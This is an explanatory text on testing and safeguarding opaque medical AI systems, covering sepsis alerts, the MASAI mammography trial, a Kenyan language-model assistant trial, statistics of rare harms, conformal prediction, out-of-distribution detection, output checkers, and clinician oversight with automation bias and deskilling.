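TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. Its developers followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 who had sepsis and triggered an alert before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of about 19%.

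*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to groups. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and the patients differed in how quickly a clinician responded to it. Clinicians may respond faster to some kinds of patient than to others.

Suppose that a quick response makes no difference to anyone. Patients with obvious sepsis have a 10% chance of dying, and patients with confusing symptoms have a 20% chance. If 80% of the quickly confirmed patients are obvious cases, their death rate is

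$$0.8\times10\% + 0.2\times20\% = 12\%.$$

If only 30% of the patients without quick confirmation are obvious cases, that group's death rate is 17%. Quick confirmation then seems to save five lives per 100 patients, even though it saves none. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, such as blood pressure, but not for unrecorded ones, such as a doctor's impression or a short-staffed night shift.

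The study is good evidence that clinicians used the system in practice, and earlier treatment of sepsis saves lives, so the benefit may well be real, but its size is much less certain. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a different alert in Thailand. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group. Randomisation makes it much more likely that the alert caused this difference, although faster antibiotics are only a step towards better survival.

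### The MASAI mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden is one of the strongest tests of an opaque model so far. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard screening or screening with AI.

In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a neural network first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

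The main danger was that a single radiologist, reassured by a low score, would miss cancers that two would have caught. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening round. They decided in advance that the AI group's rate could be at most 20% higher than the standard group's.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
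| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI group passed. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which Lund University headlined as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the confidence interval also allows for an 18% increase in the rate. The trial is convincing evidence that AI-supported screening was not much worse, but weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

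The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, but the number of interval cancers differed by only 11. Most of the 76 extra cancers behind the higher sensitivity would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may help many of these women, but some may have had tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

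Nobody had to understand the network to obtain these results. Random assignment made the two groups similar in age, breast density and characteristics that nobody recorded. If the network had used a shortcut that led radiologists to miss many cancers, the interval cancer rate would probably have risen. A shortcut that harmed only a few women could have gone unnoticed among the 82 interval cancers. The trial tested the network together with radiologists, so it provides little evidence about how safe the network would be by itself.

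### A language-model assistant in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an assistant that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. The trial took place in 16 Kenyan clinics staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients, because an officer who learned something from the assistant might apply it to the next patient.

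The study compared 9,347 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the assistant group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and only 90 to the assistant group.

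Expert reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the assistant more highly than those of officers without it. The assistant didn't clearly improve patients' health, perhaps because most patients recover from minor illnesses whatever treatment they get. The trial is therefore a reason not to judge assistants by the quality of their text.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 records from a similar assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the assistant in their trial, but warn that the trial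 was too small to rule out rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect test, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

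$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than 1% of cases.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Patients needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 within a group that makes up 1% of patients | 3,000,000 |

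A single failure raises the second figure from 30,000 to about 47,000. In the Kenyan trial of 4,693 patients, reviewers linked none of the serious events to the assistant, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560. At that rate, a country where a million patients use such an assistant each year could have more than 600 serious injuries or deaths annually.

Developers who suspect a problem in a small group can recruit 30,000 patients from that group instead of testing 3 million. But if the model is opaque, they may not know which group to recruit.

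The rule also assumes that testers recognise a failure when they see one. Often they cannot tell whether a patient died because of bad advice or because of the disease, and can only compare how often patients die with and without the system. To detect an increase $d$ over a background rate $p$, a trial with the usual 80% chance of success needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

patients in each group. Treatment failed for about 2% of the Kenyan patients. If an assistant caused one extra failure per 10,000 patients, a trial would need about 31 million patients in each group to detect it.

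Software engineers struggled to establish very high reliability through testing long before hospitals used neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) considered aircraft systems that may fail at most once in a billion hours. Testing one copy for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. They also showed that running several independently written programs side by side does not solve the problem, because confirming that the programs fail independently would require similarly long tests.

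Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a certain time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for the same time again. The same holds for patients. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, the chance that a system with no failures in $n$ cases will also get through the next $n$ is

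$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}.$$

To expect more of a system than its record supports, a tester needs other evidence, such as a hard limit or knowledge of how the system works. An opaque model provides little of this other evidence, which is the main practical drawback of opacity for testing.

Medical tools rarely need to be as reliable as aircraft controls. Radiologists miss cancer in far more than one in 10,000 of the mammograms that contain it, so a trial of ordinary size can show that an AI system does about as well. The number of cases needed becomes a serious obstacle when the feared failure is rare, severe and of a kind that doctors would not make.

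### Trials of authorised devices

Most devices have had far less testing than the one in the MASAI trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's published summaries, read the registry entries and searched for publications.

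| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or similar quantities rather than patient-centred outcomes such as death, serious illness and the ability to carry out daily activities. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, and 16 had between 100 and 500. Even if a system had no failures in a trial of 500 patients, its true failure rate could still be 1 in 167.

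These counts are probably too low. FDA's summaries do not mention every trial, some were unavailable in full, and manufacturers may have unpublished studies. MASAI seems to be missing. It used an FDA-cleared product and took place only in Sweden, but the review lists no trials held in a single country outside the US (it could not determine where one trial took place). But the table slightly overstates the number of prospective trials, because Abulibdeh and colleagues elsewhere classify four of the 34 as retrospective.

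The general finding is still believable, because *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* describes a separate review of 691 devices, only six of which had a reported randomised trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues partly blame the most common route to the US market, where a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but usually doesn't have to show that it helps patients. Many of these devices do modest jobs for which a large trial would be excessive. But the review did not sort them by risk, so it does not show how many of those without a reported randomised trial could seriously harm someone.

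### New hospitals and later versions

A trial result may not hold at hospitals that did not take part. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published tests, reports an average AUC of 0.89 for mammography models working alone, but predicts a value anywhere between 0.73 and 0.96 for a new screening programme. Local validation can narrow this range before a hospital starts using a model. It costs much less than a trial, but it measures only accuracy, so it cannot show whether local staff will use the model as well as the Swedish radiologists did.

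Trials are also slow compared with the pace of software releases. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. The Kenyan trial was much quicker, but its results appeared 11 months after the last patient enrolled. A manufacturer can release several versions in that time. Each version is a different model, and if it is opaque, nobody can tell by inspecting it which of the old results still apply.

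The randomised trial MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares this with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. In MASAI, a second radiologist read any mammogram that scored 10, so the new version might well catch more cancers. But the improvement was measured retrospectively, and the randomised evidence from MASAI applies to the older version.

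## Systems that abstain or check outputs during use

A trial can estimate how often a system fails, but it cannot identify which individual answers are wrong during later use. Developers can add controls that examine each case while the system runs. Some make the system abstain from answering and pass the case to a person. Others check an answer before a clinician or patient sees it. Both kinds have to recognise likely mistakes, whereas a cap on insulin doses works even if nobody can tell whether a particular dose is a mistake. These controls tend to perform worst on unusual cases that look ordinary.

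### The reject option

Software with a reject option answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. A classifier's confidence is usually the probability it gives to its preferred diagnosis. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 60 wrong, mostly scans on which its confidence is low. The threshold then has the following effect:

| Threshold | Scans deferred to a radiologist | Errors among the scans answered |
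|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) |
| 80% | 100 | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |
| 95% | 250 | 10 of 750 (1.3%) |
| 99% | 500 | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

Deferring the first 100 scans avoids 30 software errors. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% avoids only eight more and gives radiologists another 250 scans to read. Radiologists will also misread some of the deferred scans, since these tend to be hard.

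The best threshold depends on what errors and deferrals cost. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a deferral cost $c$. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the software should defer when

$$1-p > c.$$

A hospital that considers a wrong answer as bad as 50 extra readings would set $c$ at 0.02 and defer every scan with confidence below 98%.

This calculation works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that confidence means little where training data are sparse. A patient with a rare combination of features may be far from the boundary between two diagnoses and get a confident answer that no evidence supports.

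*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a network that names surgical instruments. When the network labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, which it had not seen in training. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to reject the familiar images first.

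### AI decisions on mammograms

Verboom and colleagues tested a reject option for breast cancer screening in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, they used 41,469 past mammograms from 15,522 women. The AI estimated the probability $p$ that the most suspicious region was malignant, and the best measure of its uncertainty was the entropy of the average estimate:

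$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is highest, at 1, when $p$ is 50%, and falls to 0.14 when $p$ is 2% or 98%. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists would have had to read 61.9% of the mammograms under hybrid reading. *Healthcare in Europe* gives a detection rate of 6.6 cancers and a recall rate of 23.7 women per 1,000 screenings, both similar to those of standard double reading.

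This would be a large saving, but the study was retrospective and included only 34 interval cancers, which are found between screenings, as can happen after a falsely reassuring result. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the journal, quotes a researcher on the study as saying "we're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist's reading. In 2022, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* tested a more cautious design on past mammograms, in which the AI decided alone only when it classified a mammogram as normal with high confidence.

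### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible diagnoses, and guarantees how often the list contains the correct one. For a skin lesion classifier with a target of at most 10% errors, it works as follows:

1. Developers collect 99 calibration cases, which are patients with confirmed diagnoses whose images they did not use in training.
2. They give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
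3. They sort the scores and take number $(99+1)\times(1-0.10)=90$, counting from the smallest. Suppose this score is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient a 60% probability of a harmless mole, 30% of melanoma and 10% of something else, the list contains the mole and melanoma. If it gives the mole 97%, the list contains only the mole.

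The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis alongside the 99 calibration scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee holds however opaque or inaccurate the model is, although a poor model will produce long lists.

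### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all patients. If the list contains the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for only 45% of the rest, the average is still

$$0.9\times95\%+0.1\times45\%=90\%.$$

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, observed this problem in a classifier for seven skin conditions. The lists met the overall target but included the correct diagnosis more often than the target rate for ordinary moles and less often for the other six conditions, including melanoma. Developers can calibrate each condition separately, but a 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 confirmed cases of every condition, even the rare ones.

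The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, true coverage (the share of lists that contain the correct diagnosis) could be about 83% at a hospital with an unlucky draw and 95% at one with a lucky draw. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also cautions that coverage in a real deployment can fall below the stated level.

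Mehrtens and colleagues advise against letting the software answer whenever the list contains a single diagnosis and deferring all other cases, because the guarantee does not cover single-diagnosis lists separately. With only two possible diagnoses, a system could meet a 90% target by giving 80% of patients a correct single diagnosis, 10% a wrong one and 10% both diagnoses. It could also meet the target by listing both diagnoses for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the other 10%, in which case all the single-diagnosis lists would be wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend methods that directly guarantee accuracy among the answered cases, although these may need thousands of calibration cases.

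The argument about ranks also requires exchangeability, which means shuffling the calibration cases and the new patient would make no statistical difference. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If a new scanner makes the model less accurate, new patients will tend to have higher scores than the calibration cases, and the correct diagnosis will be missing from more than 10% of lists. In tests on images of lymph node tissue, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the guarantee failed at two new clinics. It also failed when they changed only the proportion of images with tumours. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

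*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that kidney disease models with a 90% coverage target achieved 97% on the original data but only 22% to 25% on patients from another source. Two of the models still gave nearly all of these patients a single answer, which was wrong about three quarters of the time. The paper presents the fall in coverage as a useful warning of distribution shift, but a hospital can measure coverage only after confirming some patients' diagnoses, so the warning comes too late for the first patients.

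### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data before trusting the model's answer. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray that accidentally enters a system for retinal photographs. A classifier that cannot reject inputs would still return an eye diagnosis.

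Many detectors use the activations inside a network. Developers record the activations $z$ for familiar images and calculate their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together. The distance of a new image from the familiar ones is

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

This formula gives more weight to unusual differences. A difference of 3 units adds 9 to $D^2$ if the activation normally varies by about 1 unit, but only 1 if it normally varies by 3 units. The software rejects images whose distance exceeds a threshold.

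In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) developed a detector of this type and tested it on chest X-rays, with normal and pneumonia images as the familiar cases. *PROTON* (2026) reports a similar test on photographs of the eye. The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one.

| Images | Disease or finding not seen before | Different patients or equipment | Unrelated images |
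|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Islam and colleagues) | 0.664 | 0.999 (children) | 1.000 |
| Eye photographs (*PROTON*) | 0.627 | 0.663 (another type of camera) | 0.845 |

Both detectors did worst on unseen diseases. To catch 95% of the chest X-rays with new findings, Islam and colleagues' detector had to flag 85% of the familiar images. In a hospital where 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a new finding, it would send 19 of those and 833 of the other 980 to a radiologist, which saves little work compared with having a radiologist read all 1,000.

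Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors of unfamiliar images on tissue images, surgical videos and brain scans. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, the model's own confidence score had an average AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance. The best detector reached 0.96, but developers had to tune it with examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital may not have. It also did much worse on a new cell type when the images came from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its strong results depended heavily on changes in appearance, such as those caused by a different scanner. A rare disease imaged on the hospital's usual scanner is therefore one of the hardest cases for a detector to flag.

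Results on tissue slides are more encouraging. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, treated the two most common types of lung cancer as familiar. Their detector had an AUC of 0.97 for benign conditions that resemble cancer and 0.87 for rare lung cancers. The familiar and unfamiliar slides came from different collections, so differences in preparation may have helped. The AUC was 0.93 in a test that avoided this problem by using a single collection, with seven rare brain tumours as familiar and 118 other types as unfamiliar. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar slides, the detector still accepted 28% of the unfamiliar ones.

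### Checking the text of language models

A language model's answer can contain a dozen claims, so a single confidence figure is of limited use. Developers often begin with retrieval, in which software searches a library of trusted documents and gives the model relevant passages before it writes. Retrieval helps, but *Large language models in healthcare* notes that it fails when the documents are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant. An output checker can then compare the answer with the sources.

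Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built such a checker with GPT-4o. The model drafts an answer from guideline passages and splits it into separate statements. The software retrieves new passages for each statement, and GPT-4o judges whether the statement is true. It rewrites those it judges false, in up to three rounds, and then corrects the answer. Medical experts reviewed the results on four sets of questions:

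| Questions | False statements caught | True statements passed | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to tune the checker) | 78% | 96% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a cancer treatment meeting | 46% | 99% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 100% | 7.7% | 3% |

The checker raised few false alarms, but outside the tuning set it missed about half of the false statements. Half of the answers about real cases still improved, probably because they started with more errors. The instructions also affected the balance between misses and false alarms. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o caught 44% of false statements in early tests, and 95% of the statements it flagged were false. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of the statements it flagged were false.

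When errors are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of a checker's flags. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written medical notes. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of these errors serious enough to affect care. At a 1.47% error rate, a checker that caught half of the invented sentences and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would catch about 74 errors in 10,000 sentences, miss 73 and raise 99 false alarms, so most of its flags would be mistaken.

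Asgari and colleagues also found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the rate of invention. A sentence-by-sentence checker cannot flag a missing warning. This is a serious gap, because most of the severe errors in the *NOHARM* tests were omissions. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) describes a checker with seven components, including one that looks for details from the user's question that the answer omits or distorts. It is much harder to check for facts that neither the question nor the answer mentions.

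### A second model for uncertain cases

The best evidence from live use comes from a sepsis alert at two emergency departments in San Diego. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) introduced the original model, which uses conformal prediction to abstain when a patient is too unlike its training data. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to review uncertain scores.

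The system raises an alarm for every score above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the doctors' notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a separate calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. For these scores, the system raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

In 754 visits during May and June 2024, the combined system detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, the same share as the original model. The proportion of alarms that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about one every hour and a half to one every six hours. Two clinicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the remaining false alarms and agreed that in 31 of them the patient had a suspected bacterial infection, so some may still have been useful.

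This is a large reduction in false alarms, but the system still missed about three in ten sepsis cases. The language model reviews only uncertain scores, so it cannot correct the first model when that model confidently scores a patient with sepsis below 0.5.

### Shared blind spots

Many of these checkers are themselves opaque networks, and they may fail on the same cases as the model they check. For example, a checker that misses 20% of errors in a test will miss about 20 of 100 new errors of the same kinds. But if 30 of the 100 come from an outdated guideline that the checker also uses, it will miss all 30 and about 14 of the other 70, or about 44 in total.

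In Vladika and colleagues' system, GPT-4o both wrote and checked the answers. This may partly explain why it missed so many false statements, though the study did not test a different model as the checker. Retrieving new passages for each statement improved the checking, which suggests that a checker benefits from information the writer did not have. Similarly, the second model in the sepsis system reads notes that the first does not use.

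Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can have blind spots too, especially if they depend on the activations of the network they protect. Gutbrod and colleagues found that even the best detector in their comparison had trouble flagging surgical images with moderate smoke. They think this is because the network had learned to identify instruments and recorded little about the background, where much of the smoke was.

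Errors caused by shortcuts are even harder to catch. A network that detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them may, with high confidence, classify a new emergency patient's collapsed lung as normal because no drain has been inserted yet. If the X-ray also resembles the training images, neither a confidence threshold nor a detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the case. A second network trained on the same hospital's images could make the same mistake.

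Testing cannot easily rule out shared failures, as Butler and Finelli showed for aircraft software. Developers can reduce them by using different training data or sources, or a simpler kind of checker. For example, ordinary software could compare every dose in an answer with a published table. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, concludes that retrieval, restricted outputs and verification can each reduce errors, but that none is enough alone.

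### When abstaining is safe

Abstaining is safe only if the patient then gets something better than the model's answer. Screening mammography meets this condition well because the women are not acutely ill, radiologists already read such images, and deferring a case delays the result only slightly. The main drawback is the time radiologists spend on deferred cases.

In an emergency, the delay caused by abstaining can itself do harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider handing a case to a person suitable only when there is enough time. For decisions that take milliseconds, they see no option except to stop the operation in a reasonable way, as a dead man's switch stops a train. A patient with sepsis has longer than that, but may still deteriorate while waiting for a doctor. If a sepsis alert shows nothing when the system abstains, a nurse may also assume that the patient's risk is low, so the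 screen should state clearly that the system has made no prediction.

Some clinics have no specialist to review deferred cases. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of its least confident X-rays, while the only clinician available would be wrong on 30%. Deferring 100 of these X-rays would lead to ten more errors, even though the model's recorded error rate would fall. The clinic might do better to show the model's answer with a clear warning, or to send the patient to a hospital if one is close enough. A chatbot creates the same problem when it refuses to answer a patient who cannot see a doctor for weeks.

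Even a hospital with specialists may not have enough of them to review every deferred scan. If it plans for 100 deferred scans a day and then installs a new scanner, a good detector may correctly reject all 1,000 of the day's scans as unfamiliar. Radiologists would then have to review them all, and an urgent case could wait for hours behind routine ones.

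## Clinicians as a safeguard

When a model abstains, a clinician takes over the case. Clinicians also review the model's confident answers and can accept or overrule each one. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) notes that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. This is an external control that works only if the clinician catches the model's errors. In experiments, clinicians caught some wrong answers but followed many others, and some AI systems were more accurate alone than with a doctor making the final decision.

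### What a reviewer needs

To act as a safeguard, a clinician has to notice that an output is wrong, which usually requires information that the model lacked or did not use. The clinician also needs time to look into the case and the authority to overrule the software. Duke Health's *Comment* gives a similar list and adds the practical ability to intervene. The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal requirements. According to *Beyond Automation*, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits and override them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

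Whether doctors have the time and authority to correct a model depends mainly on the hospital, but opacity makes the model's errors harder to notice. A doctor who doubts a CURB-65 score can check its five items and see that someone forgot to record the patient's confusion. A neural network that puts the risk of sepsis at 4% gives the doctor nothing similar to check. The doctor can find an error only by assessing the risk separately and comparing the two estimates, which is often the work the software was supposed to save.

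Opacity also makes independent information harder to use. Suppose the patient's daughter mentions that he has been confused since the morning. The 4% may be about right if the network has already factored this in from the nurse's notes, but the true risk could be much higher if it has not. The doctor cannot tell which, and so does not know whether to adjust the figure.

People defer to an AI system more when its answers are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may also become less vigilant if a model rarely makes mistakes. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day with a model that is wrong on one in 200 would see an error about once every four days.

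### Wrong advice in experiments

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

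| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers chose how often the suggestions would be wrong, so these figures measure how strongly a suggestion can sway a radiologist but are weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

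Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the participants, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

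Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted it, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

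The course did not make these doctors immune to flawed advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI.

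*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff, of whom 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. Over-reliance is harder to recognise in oneself. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, but did not seem able to tell whether its influence had helped or harmed them.

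*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in live care in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not the chatbot had assisted. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes apart, so doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a wrong suggestion.

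### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on AI for years may become worse at the task and therefore worse at noticing the AI's errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6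 to 10.5).

Zhou points out that the study was observational, so differences between the earlier and later patients could explain part of the drop. The researchers adjusted for several of these differences but did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

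*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
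| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If this explanation is right, doctors whom a hospital relies on to check an AI system may not regain any lost skill, because they use the system all the time.

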